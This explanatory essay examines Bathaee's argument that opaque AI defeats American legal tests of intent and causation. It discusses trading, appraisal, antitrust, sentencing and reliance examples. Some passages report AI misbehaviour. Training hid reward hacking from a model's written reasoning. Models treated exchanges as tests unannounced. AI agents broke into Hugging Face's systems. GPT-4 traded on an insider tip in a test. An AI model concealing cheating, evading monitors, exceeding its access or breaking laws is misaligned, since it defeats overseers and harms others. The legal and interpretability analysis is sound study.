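# Yavar Bathaee's argument that black-box AI defeats legal tests of intent and causation

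## The article and what it means by a black box

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* is an article by the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee, published in the spring 2018 issue of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Bathaee argues that two of the most common tests in American law, of what a person intended and of what caused a harm, stop working when a computer system makes the decision and nobody can explain or predict what the system does. If a trading program manipulates a market, and its owner neither told it to do so nor could have known that it would, there is no person whose intent a prosecutor could prove. The problem would be greatest where the penalties are heaviest, since criminal, securities and antitrust law all rely on intent. He proposes making liability easier to establish as a system becomes less transparent and people supervise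 it less.

At the time, Bathaee was an associate at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, with a law degree and a degree in computer science and engineering. The article explains learning algorithms for about nine pages before it reaches any legal test. He has since become a litigator at the New York firm Bathaee Dunne, and Law360's *Yavar Bathaee (New York, NY)* lists antitrust cases filed as recently as February 2026.

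### What a court has to find

In American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about or know with substantial certainty that it will follow. The equivalent in securities fraud is scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Causation is the link between the conduct and the harm, and showing that one led to the other is rarely enough. Under the rule of proximate cause, a careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and an investor who sues over a false statement must usually have relied on it.

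Nobody can observe an intention directly, so courts reconstruct it from testimony, cross-examination, and e-mails, memos and recorded telephone calls that show what people knew and wanted. When the documents are not enough, judges and juries rely on assumptions about how people ordinarily behave, such as that a defendant who threatens a witness probably has something to hide, or that a past crime may reveal a motive. All these methods depend on the actor being human, which is where Bathaee's worry begins.

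In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) question whether the law depends so heavily on seeing into minds. They argue that intent "has never been a simple report on inner mental states" and that courts infer it, impute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact in order to allocate blame and manage risk. If they are right, an unreadable machine is a less novel problem than it looks, because courts have long decided cases without reading anybody's mind. But courts still need evidence from which to infer intent. A trader's e-mails are evidence of what the trader wanted, whereas the behaviour of a program that taught itself to trade may reveal very little about the people who set it running. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin see a related difficulty well beyond finance, in free speech, copyright and criminal law, where liability also depends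 on what the actor had in mind.

### Two sources of opacity

The argument concerns only programs that learn from data. Bathaee uses university admissions to show how they differ from traditional programs. A traditional program might multiply an applicant's test score by 10 and grade average by 6, adjust for the difficulty of the applicant's school, and admit the top tenth. Anyone who reads the code can tell why a given student got in. A learning program receives the same facts and a history of past admissions, and works out its own rule.

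In the simplest case, people can read the rule a program has learned. To predict how fast someone runs a mile, a program can start from the formula *A* × height + *B* × weight + *C* × age, compare its predictions with real times, and adjust *A*, *B* and *C* until the total squared error is as small as possible. Everything the program has learned is then in those three numbers. Bathaee describes two ways that larger systems lose this legibility.

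Bathaee says one reason an AI can be a black box is complexity, and his example is the deep neural network. Such a network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds them up, transforms the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is usually right. No programmer writes a rule into any one neuron, and the decision comes from thousands of them working together. A cluster of neurons may respond to something recognisable, such as an eye in a photograph, but much of what they pick out looks like noise to a person. Bathaee compares what the network learns to knowing how to ride a bicycle, a skill that a rider can describe at length without enabling anyone else to balance.

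Bathaee's other source of opacity is dimensionality, which he illustrates with the support vector machine, an older and structurally simpler method. Such a program might have to tell men from women by height and weight. Each person is a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the program draws a line between the two groups. Many lines would separate them, so it picks the one with the widest gap on either side, which is expected to sort new cases best. With a third measurement, the line becomes a plane. With a thousand, it becomes a boundary in a thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, and a mathematical technique called the kernel trick allows that boundary to curve. Bathaee concludes that a support vector machine with dozens or hundreds of inputs is a black box despite its simple structure.

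This part of the case is weaker than the part about neural networks. Being unable to picture a boundary is not the same as being unable to understand it. When the boundary is flat, the whole rule is a weighted sum,

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

where each *x* is a fact about the case, each *w* is the weight on that fact, and the sign of the total gives the answer. An expert can read off the weights one by one whether there are three of them or a thousand. Curved boundaries do cause trouble, because the influence of one fact then depends on the values of the others, and no single list of weights describes it. But in that case the obstacle is the interaction between inputs, and their sheer number matters less. It is arguably complexity again under another name.

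### Strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee defines the black box problem as the inability to fully understand how an AI system makes its decisions and the inability to predict them. He divides the problem into two grades.

A strong black box is entirely opaque. No one can determine how it arrived at a decision, which information was decisive, or how its inputs rank in importance, even by reverse engineering its outputs afterwards. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to rank its inputs loosely by importance, which may allow limited and imprecise predictions. Bathaee argues that legal tests of intent and causation mostly fail altogether for strong black boxes but may survive, with serious difficulty, for weak ones.

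A loose ranking of a program's inputs by importance is less informative than it sounds. An imaginary lender's program scores applicants on income (0 to 10, multiplied by 6), years in their current job (0 to 10, multiplied by 3) and whether they live in a favoured postcode (2 points if so). It grants a loan at 50 points or more. Income can contribute up to 60 points, job tenure 30 and the postcode only 2, so any sensible ranking puts the postcode last. But if two applicants differ only in postcode and just one gets a loan, the postcode decided the outcome.

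| | Income | Years in job | Postcode | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 5 × 6 = 30 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 2 | 50 | Loan |
| Applicant B | 5 × 6 = 30 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 0 | 48 | Refusal |

The postcode changes the outcome in only 6 of the 121 possible combinations of income and tenure, and Applicant B has one of those six. If B claims that the lender discriminates by neighbourhood, a report that postcodes hardly matter overall would be true but would mislead the court about the only decision in dispute. The toy lender's arithmetic is visible, but in a learned system a similar dependence could be hidden among thousands of weights, and an expert might be able to offer only the ranking.

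### Questioning a system that still runs

The same example suggests an objection to the premise. B's lawyer can test the program without reading it, by resubmitting B's application with a different postcode and seeing the refusal become a loan. Anyone who can run a system can do this for one applicant or ten thousand, and the results will give at least a rough ranking of the inputs by importance. By Bathaee's own definitions, such a system is at most a weak black box. A system would be a strong black box only if no experiment of this kind revealed such a ranking, and it is hard to name a working program for which that is true.

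Bathaee partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he calls both categories idealisations and adds that real systems may show only some of the constraints. This matters because his most sweeping conclusion, that the legal tests fail completely, applies to strong black boxes. If those are rare, most disputes will involve weak black boxes, for which he accepts that the tests can still function in a "limited" way.

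*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), takes the comparison with people much further. They observe that the law forbids discrimination, but human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often cannot tell whether anyone has discriminated. They grant that algorithms are in a sense opaque, even mathematically. But they expect software to offer forms of transparency that people cannot when discrimination has to be proved, because an investigator can "examine and interrogate the entire decision process". A bank cannot rerun a loan officer's decision with one fact about the customer changed, and the officer's sincere account of the reasons may be wrong. Their shorter companion paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), attributes the advantage to specificity, because an algorithm's builders must spell out far more than a human decision-maker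 usually does.

That is a good reply to the idea that software is always harder to question than a person, but it has conditions. The main one, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, is that the benefits depend on appropriate legal requirements. An outsider also needs access to the system, and somebody must have kept a working copy. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated. METR, as quoted by Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reported that it could not query the main model involved, and that according to OpenAI the company's own researchers could not either. This lack of access, rather than anything about neural networks or geometry, made the system close to a strong black box for the people trying to reconstruct the episode.

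Querying also works best where the inputs are few and well defined, as in a loan application, which has a postcode field to change. An AI agent that has spent hours reading web pages and running code has no such list of fields, and a small change early on may lead it to take entirely different steps. Experiments can still show that a change made a difference, but they are less good at showing why.

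### Written reasoning and internal activity in 2026

Bathaee assumed that a black-box system would decide much as people do but be unable to communicate its reasons. That assumption is now dated, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, routinely write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators can read this reasoning much as they would read a trader's e-mails, and it would be very valuable evidence if it were reliable.

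Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures on how training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behaviour. Google's researchers analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training had acted directly on the written reasoning. They looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating the grader instead of doing the task. Over the run, the vocabulary of cheating in the written reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while the features of solutions that go with cheating rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly level, which suggests that the pressure was the cause. One small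 run cannot establish how often this happens in commercial systems, but it does show that training can reduce mentions of cheating without reducing the cheating itself. Traders who learn that compliance officers read their e-mail may adapt in a similar way, though a court can still question a trader under oath.

The written record of a model's reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, whose team works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it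 acted. A court asks nearly the same question about a defendant.

The tools for answering this question are better than anything available in 2018. Each step of a language model's computation is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe such a list in plain language and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, they used the method to find cases in which the model treated an exchange as a test without mentioning it, and they confirmed these findings by other means. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and an opposing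 lawyer would challenge that first.

More modest tools detect one thing at a time. Researchers at the start-up Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

Some recent work disputes the claim that no single neuron does a distinct job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative responses, taken separately) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons on its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. The Information's *The Controversial AI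 Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes its reception. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that individual neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than purpose-built classifiers, and that they help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours.

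So Bathaee probably overstated how illegible the parts of a network are. His claim about whole decisions is better supported. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term programme of fully explaining neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's researchers announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Even if every neuron were correctly labelled, an expert witness would still have to show which ones made the difference in the particular decision before the court, as the postcode did in Applicant B's.

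## Why opacity defeats tests of intent

Courts had trouble finding intent behind trading software even before the software could learn. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. The early programs mostly followed rules people had written in advance, yet early lawsuits against the firms largely failed. In one commodities case, a federal court required a "conscious object of influencing prices", so knowing that their trades might move the market was not enough to make the defendants liable. In securities cases, judges dismissed complaints that did not explain how the programs deliberately distorted prices. Bathaee expects intent to be much harder to prove when the software can learn.

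### The decoy program

Prosecutors had more success with Michael Coscia, a commodities trader accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept. According to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), Coscia commissioned a program that placed small and large orders simultaneously on opposite sides of the market. To buy cheaply, such a program might enter a small order to buy and several large orders to sell. The large orders look like a glut to other traders, so the price drops, the small order goes through, and the program cancels the large ones. Coscia was sentenced to 36 months in prison, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

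Bathaee attributes the conviction to the testimony of the programmer, Jeremiah Park, who told the jury that Coscia had wanted the program to act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when another trader began to accept one of them, or once the small orders had gone through. At the appeal hearing, one judge highlighted Park's evidence as critical to showing intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017).

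Besides the testimony, the court relied on the program's cancellation settings and on Coscia's trading record, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Coscia accounted for 96 per cent of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on one exchange, and only 0.08 per cent of his large orders on another were filled. The settings mattered because honest traders cancel orders too. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that a lawful trader intends to cancel an order only if something happens later, whereas a spoofer never wants the order filled.

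If a neural network had taught itself to spoof, prosecutors could not call a programmer like Park to testify or point to a cancellation rule in the code. They would still have the trading record, but it would show only what the system did, not what its owner wanted. The record might be just as lopsided, or it might be less so. Bathaee imagines a program that trades honestly 90 per cent of the time and spoofs the rest, so its owner could point to hundreds of thousands of legitimate trades.

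Intent still separates a lawful order from a crime. Two traders can place identical orders, and only the one who planned to withdraw them has committed fraud. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit held that spoofing is fraud, ruling against three former JPMorgan traders who argued that their spoof orders had not misrepresented any essential part of the bargain (Quinn Emanuel, *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*).

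### A system told only to make money

Bathaee calls this kind of test effect intent, because it depends on whether a person meant to cause the unlawful result. His example is a trading system built from neural networks. Its designer gives it the sole goal of making a profit, and access to a Twitter account, news feeds and live prices for thousands of securities. Within months it is making money. It rapidly places orders, cancels many of them, and retweets news stories before and after it trades. It cannot check whether a story is true, and may have learned only that certain kinds of story move prices. Then a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, the system profits, and investors sue its designer for fraud.

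The designer can truthfully say that nobody told the system to spoof or to spread false news. Failing to forbid it may have been careless, but that does not establish purpose. Bathaee concludes that under tests that require purpose, "there will almost never be any liability". Even with a weak black box, an expert could say which sorts of tweet influenced the system but could not reconstruct its strategy.

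The defence is strongest when the system is first deployed. By the time of the crash, the designer has seen the cancelled orders and retweets accumulate. Bathaee acknowledges this difficulty only when he discusses his remedy, where he says that blind reliance on a system nobody understands may itself be evidence of scienter or wilful blindness. He adds in a footnote that a trader whose system keeps placing and cancelling orders may suspect spoofing, and could count as wilfully blind if he then fails to monitor or limit the system.

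Bathaee takes his strict definition of wilful blindness from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to understand a neural network would not meet this test, but turning off the alerts about cancelled orders might. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge more easily than for purpose, so a prosecutor who must prove that the designer aimed to move prices could still lose.

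Many claims, however, require much less than purpose. Recklessness usually suffices for securities fraud. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not have to prove scienter under two of the three parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the offer and sale of securities, so negligence is enough. If the imaginary system sold shares at a price inflated by a false retweet, the SEC could try suing under those two parts, although private investors generally cannot.

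| Claim | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Criminal spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before execution |
| Securities fraud, Section 10(b) | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| SEC claim under Section 17(a)(2) or (3) | Negligence |
| Misleading prospectus, Section 12(a)(2) | None for the buyer to prove, but the seller can escape by proving reasonable care |
| False fact in a registration statement, Section 11, against the issuer | None |

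Opacity weakens tests of intent most in the table's first row, where the penalty is prison. It matters less in the lower rows because a judge can ask how carefully people tested and monitored the system, so "impossible" is too strong for securities law as a whole.

Securities scholars often share Bathaee's worry without drawing it from his work. Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, cite him to explain what a black box is. When they argue that nobody may be able to prove a programmer's intent, they rely on Fletcher's own earlier work and on a 2016 article by Yesha Yadav, which Bathaee also cites repeatedly. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, extend the concern to trading systems that might learn to collude. Barr and co-authors, in *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms,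 and Manipulation Law*, cite his article only in a "see also" note.

### Appraisals that nobody can explain

Other tests concern a person's reasons, and Bathaee calls these tests of "basis intent." In his main example, a bank uses AI to appraise houses, lends against them, bundles the loans into securities and includes the appraisals in the offering documents. The appraisals turn out to be wrong, and an investor sues.

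The bank's state of mind matters because courts treat valuations as opinions rather than statements of fact. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The bank can say that it built a sophisticated system, checked it against past sales and believed the results.

Under *Omnicare*, investors can also sue over an opinion if the speaker omits facts about its basis and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Bathaee argues that a black box defeats this kind of claim too. Suppose the investor alleges that the system ignored the size of the houses. The bank replies that the system received the square footage of every house, and perhaps that it gave more weight to the number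 of bathrooms. Nobody can show that the weighting was wrong, so the bank is "functionally immune" from claims about omissions.

A footnote qualifies this immunity by assuming that the bank designed and tested the system properly, which weakens the argument considerably. The Court's hypothetical company failed to inquire properly, and a bank that never compared its appraisals with actual sales would be in much the same position. An investor could prove that failure from test reports, e-mails and error rates without examining how the network works. Bathaee's argument is stronger on timing, because an investor has to make specific allegations before gaining access to any of those records, and may have only prices that look wrong to go on.

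SEC enforcement suggests that cases about algorithms often depend on what people said about the algorithms. Fletcher and Le describe a 2011 case in which three investment advisers concealed a quantitative-model error that had cost investors $217 million. They also describe one against Wealthfront, an automated investment adviser, over its statements about a strategy for reducing clients' taxes. In 31 per cent of the enrolled accounts, its software had failed to flag trades that could undermine the strategy. The concealment was deliberate and the software failure was unintentional, but the SEC did not need to know why an algorithm produced its output in either case.

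### Rivals, reasons and prices

Bathaee's other example of basis intent comes from antitrust. Even monopolists may usually choose whom they deal with, but he discusses an exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of the fourth, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the first owner because the refusal made no business sense except as a way to hurt a rival.

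Bathaee then imagines a dominant software company that uses AI to strip poorly performing features from its next product. The AI removes a feature that a competitor's product depends on. The feature may have been slow, or the company may have deployed the AI because it was likely to remove that feature, or may have given it profit figures that favoured removing whatever rivals relied on. He says nobody could tell which explanation was true by examining the AI afterwards.

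This is a weaker example than the trading system. Bathaee supposes there is evidence that the company wanted to harm its rival, so the missing piece is the link between that wish and the removal of the feature, not the intent itself. The court can also test the company's excuse without knowing the AI's reasons, because engineers can run the product with and without the feature and compare its speed. If the product runs no faster without the feature, the excuse looks weak.

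The example concerns one company's refusal to deal, which falls under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Price-fixing falls under Section 1, which requires an agreement between separate parties, and Bathaee does not analyse that requirement. Later writers have extended the concern to price-fixing. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, surveys the debate over pricing algorithms that arrive at high prices without their owners ever speaking to each other.

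In a hypothetical market, two shops each earn 10 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for a week, but the other retaliates and both earn 5 for the next three weeks. The first shop gains 5 and then loses 15. Two pricing programs that learn by trial and error can each learn to avoid undercutting, which keeps prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and American courts have long held it lawful because there is no agreement.

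Chen reports that several simulations have produced this behaviour but that the results depend heavily on the design. In one, programs that learned only from the prices they had charged came to set prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned kept their prices competitive. Prices can also rise without collusion. A study of online pharmacies found that retailers with faster software could undercut slower rivals so reliably that the slower ones stopped competing on price.

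None of this depends on opacity. Even if both programs were short and easy to read, and both owners admitted wanting high prices, there would still be no agreement. Bathaee's general worry that rules made for people fit software badly therefore extends to pricing algorithms, but they do little to support his particular claim about black boxes. Chen thinks lawyers have spent too long treating algorithms like human conspirators, and would instead regulate the algorithms' data and design.

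The cases that had succeeded as of Chen's account in May 2026 all alleged familiar human conduct, in which competitors passed confidential information through a common service. The Justice Department agreed in November 2025 to settle its claims against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Federal judges had allowed private suits to proceed against RealPage, its competitor Yardi, and MultiPlan, a pricing service for health insurers. A suit over hotel room prices failed without such an allegation, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025. In a California case against Yardi, the plaintiffs' access to the source code helped the defendant. They lost because they could not prove from the code that landlords' confidential data had been shared.

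Some states have passed laws instead of waiting for the courts. New York now treats the use of certain rent-setting software as an unlawful agreement, and RealPage has sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. Connecticut has barred rent recommendations based on competitors' private data. California no longer requires complaints to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, and it has banned coercing others into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends. These laws either ban a practice outright or make an agreement easier to establish, and neither approach requires anyone to determine an algorithm's goal.

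### Sentencing without a prejudiced judge

Bathaee's third category, gatekeeping intent, covers requirements that decide whether a claim can go forward. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that someone challenging a neutral law under the Constitution must show an intent to discriminate, not only that the law burdens one race more than another.

Bathaee imagines an unprejudiced judge who sentences offenders with help from an AI trained on past sentences. If past judges were harsher on Black defendants, and postcode correlates with race, the system may learn to recommend longer sentences for people from certain postcodes. Neither the judge nor the software intends to discriminate. A defendant can show that sentences differ by race, but under *Davis* that is not enough. The case will probably end before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, so no expert will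 have examined the system.

Opacity accounts for only part of the injustice in this example. If an expert gained access to the system, changed the postcode on a thousand files and found that sentences rose, that would prove that postcode affects sentences, but not that the judge, or whoever bought the system, wanted Black defendants to serve longer. A transparent formula with the same weight on postcode could also survive *Davis*. Bathaee acknowledges that the rule already defeats many claims against human officials. AI adds a way for the prejudice of earlier judges to affect new sentences through the training data, after those judges have left the bench.

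### Whose intention counts

One reply to Bathaee is that he looks for intent in the wrong place. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people begin every machine-learning system by choosing its objective, the formula that defines success. They then choose the training data, decide where to deploy the system and what it may do, write the prompts, and monitor it or fail to. Hilbert would trace these choices and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

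This reply works well for the trading system. Somebody chose profit as the only goal and somebody connected a Twitter account, both deliberate acts that leave records even if the network is opaque. But intending to make money is different from intending to manipulate a market. Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output itself, which is close to Bathaee's point about effect intent. Hilbert also lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the remaining gaps. The reply identifies people to hold responsible but does not show that they had the state of mind a criminal statute requires.

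Courts could instead impute the missing intent, as Gervais and Nay point out they often do. That is easier when a court can start from a human state of mind, as when it attributes an employee's knowledge to a company. With the trading system, a court would have to decide whose knowledge to use and as of when.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange caused B2C2's program to sell ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of the mistake. No one at B2C2 had known anything when the trades went through, so the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program up to the trades. He had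 set the extreme price as a precaution in case market data ran out, without planning to exploit anyone's error, and B2C2 won.

Like the *Coscia* court, the Singapore judges looked to the state of mind of a person behind the software. They could do so because the program was deterministic, meaning that it did what its programmer had written and would do the same again in the same conditions. If a system learns its own strategy, the programmer may never have thought about the trade in dispute, and the rule would then help the defendant. A court could look instead at what the operator knew while the system was running, but the judges in *Quoine* did not have to decide that. *Quoine* was also a contract case, and it does not bind American courts.

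Language-model agents complicate Bathaee's argument because they can write out reasoning that looks like a confession. In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat discusses an experiment in which Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated portfolio to manage. The researchers put the model under pressure by telling it that the company was doing badly, then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger and warned that trading on it was forbidden. When the model traded anyway, it usually wrote in its reasoning that doing so was illegal. The researchers had designed the test to provoke misconduct, and Manabat, who does not cite Bathaee, knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI.

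But these reasons belong to the software, which nobody can prosecute, and they do not show that anyone at the firm knew. Manabat recommends that firms make agents "think out loud" so that people can monitor them, and require human approval for every action. If a firm followed only the first half of that advice, and a supervisor saw one such entry in the log and then told staff to stop reading the log, a prosecutor would have some evidence of wilful blindness.

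## Why opacity defeats tests of causation

A plaintiff who does not have to prove intent must still prove causation. Bathaee divides causation tests into two families. Conduct-regulating causation limits how far liability extends, and its main example is proximate cause, which limits liability to foreseeable harm. Conduct-nexus causation, which includes reliance in fraud cases and standing in federal court, requires a connection between the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's harm. He argues that black-box AI defeats proximate cause because nobody can predict what it will do, and the nexus tests because nobody can reconstruct its decision afterwards.

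### Harm that nobody could foresee

Courts limit liability to foreseeable harm partly to encourage precautions. A firm that must pay for harm it should have foreseen has a reason to look for dangers, but making it pay for freak accidents would do little to change its behaviour.

Bathaee argues that even the creator of a black-box AI cannot foresee its conduct, because the AI may find an obscure pattern in a huge quantity of data, reach a counter-intuitive solution or act faster than any person could. If the creator cannot foresee it, he reasons, a reasonable person cannot either. Liability then no longer depends on whether anyone took sensible precautions, and the causation test becomes "an arbitrary cutoff". He cites flash crashes, in which much simpler trading programs reacted to one another and moved prices further than anyone was likely to have predicted.

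Bathaee's argument is weakest where it infers that a harm was unforeseeable because the AI's decision was unpredictable. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Anyone can foresee that a self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, even if nobody can predict which shadow the car will misread. Similarly, the designer of Bathaee's trading system could not have known which false story it would retweet. But the designer had given a Twitter account to a system that could not check whether a story was true, so it was fairly obvious that the system might mislead other investors.

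Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes the same objection. Herbosch cites Bathaee's article to support the point that deep networks are hard to understand, but also as an example of legal writing that exaggerates how unpredictable AI is. Herbosch argues that existing systems perform specific tasks, so the harms they might cause, such as a faulty analysis or a collision, are easy to identify. Herbosch accepts that this could change as systems become more autonomous.

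Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls today's general-purpose models "polymathic and protean". A company that uses one model to write software, answer customers and manage money has many more possible harms to foresee. But experience makes more of those harms foreseeable. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to have safety protocols against behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it. After those laws, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a developer would struggle to convince a court that hacking by an AI agent was unforeseeable.

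Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks arguing impossibility would backfire, because releasing a product with a large and uncontrollable risk can itself be careless, and admitting to the risk might invite punitive damages. The lawsuits are few and recent, but if Bathaee were right about proximate cause, defendants would probably be trying this argument.

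Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, identifies a problem that this reply does not solve. It concerns people who take advice from AI, such as doctors. The tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot, so a doctor often cannot tell a mistaken recommendation from an inspired one. Selbst concludes that such errors are unforeseeable in practice, and that negligence law "ceases to function" when they are the rule.

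Suppose that doctors working alone miss 5 tumours in every 1,000 and a tool misses only 2. A hospital that adopts the tool acts sensibly, knowing that it will still miss about 2 in every 1,000. If no doctor can tell which ones, a careful doctor might not have done anything differently. The patients whose tumours are missed then lose their cases because nobody was careless, not because the harm was unforeseeable. Herbosch proposes that the court examine the decision to rely on the tool and how closely the doctor supervised it. That helps patients whose hospital chose a bad tool, but not patients like these. Negligence law has never compensated patients for bad luck when their doctors were careful, and Selbst worries that AI will make such losses routine.

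### An investor who cannot explain a purchase

Bathaee's example of reliance is unusual because the opaque system belongs to the victim. A large investor uses AI to choose privately traded securities. The investor buys into a company that has lied about an important research project, which is a sham. To win a lawsuit over the lie, the investor must show that it relied on it.

The investor can show what information its system received, perhaps including the research spending in the company's accounts. But the system may have given that figure no weight, or too little to affect any decision. The investor may have no other evidence, because no human fund manager can testify about the purchase.

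The best evidence would be what Bathaee calls a snapshot, a preserved copy of the model from the time of the purchase. An expert could give the copy the same information with the false parts corrected. If the copy doesn't buy, the lie caused the purchase. The copy must date from the purchase because a system that keeps learning may respond differently a month later. Bathaee thinks the investor will probably need a snapshot even for a weak black box, where experts can roughly rank the inputs by importance. Without one, the company can reply that nobody has shown that research spending was decisive.

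Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects to the "black box" label partly because current systems give the same output whenever the input and all other relevant conditions are the same. That makes a rerun informative, although it does not explain a decision. If the system's choices involve unrecorded randomness, the expert can run the copy many times.

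| Purchases in 100 runs with the lie | Purchases in 100 runs with the truth | Purchases that depended on the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | At least 70 of 90 (78 per cent) |
| 90 | 60 | At most 40 of 90 (44 per cent) |

In the top row of this invented example, at most 20 of the 90 purchases would have happened anyway, so the lie caused at least 70. That is enough for a civil court, which requires only that causation be more likely than not. In the bottom row, at least 50 of the 90 would have happened anyway, so the investor would probably lose. The expert can reach either result without knowing how the network works.

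Bathaee still maintains that a snapshot would not help with a strong black box, because it would be impossible to tell whether the system gave the research project any weight. But an expert can test any copy that runs, like the imaginary lender's program, and reliance requires proof only that the false figure mattered, not an explanation of why.

The practical obstacles are more serious. The investor may not have kept a copy, though it can prevent this problem because it runs the system. Herbosch suggests making record-keeping part of the duty to develop and deploy AI carefully. The expert must also decide what an honest company would have reported. This could be no research spending, or the same spending on research that produced nothing, and the two corrections may give different results. Bathaee doubts that shifting the burden of proof to the company would help, because the company would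 have to explain the same black box. It would also need access to the investor's system.

### When the market does the relying

Investors in listed shares can often avoid this problem. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed them to presume reliance when a security trades on an efficient market, meaning one whose prices quickly reflect public information. A public lie about an important matter will distort the price in such a market, so anyone who buys trusting that price has relied on the lie indirectly, even without reading it.

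An investor whose AI buys listed shares would not have to show that the system had processed the false statement. The company could rebut the presumption of reliance by proving that the statement did not affect the price, or that this investor would have bought the shares even knowing that the price was distorted. The company would need evidence of how the investor's system made decisions to prove the latter, so opacity would hurt its defense.

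Bathaee's investor cannot use the presumption because privately traded securities have no public market price for the lie to distort. His argument therefore applies much more to private purchases than to ordinary shareholder lawsuits. But people usually negotiate and check private purchases, and they can testify about what the seller told them. The argument is strongest when a fund lets software buy private securities without human review and keeps no copy of the software.

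### The landowner and the drilling licence

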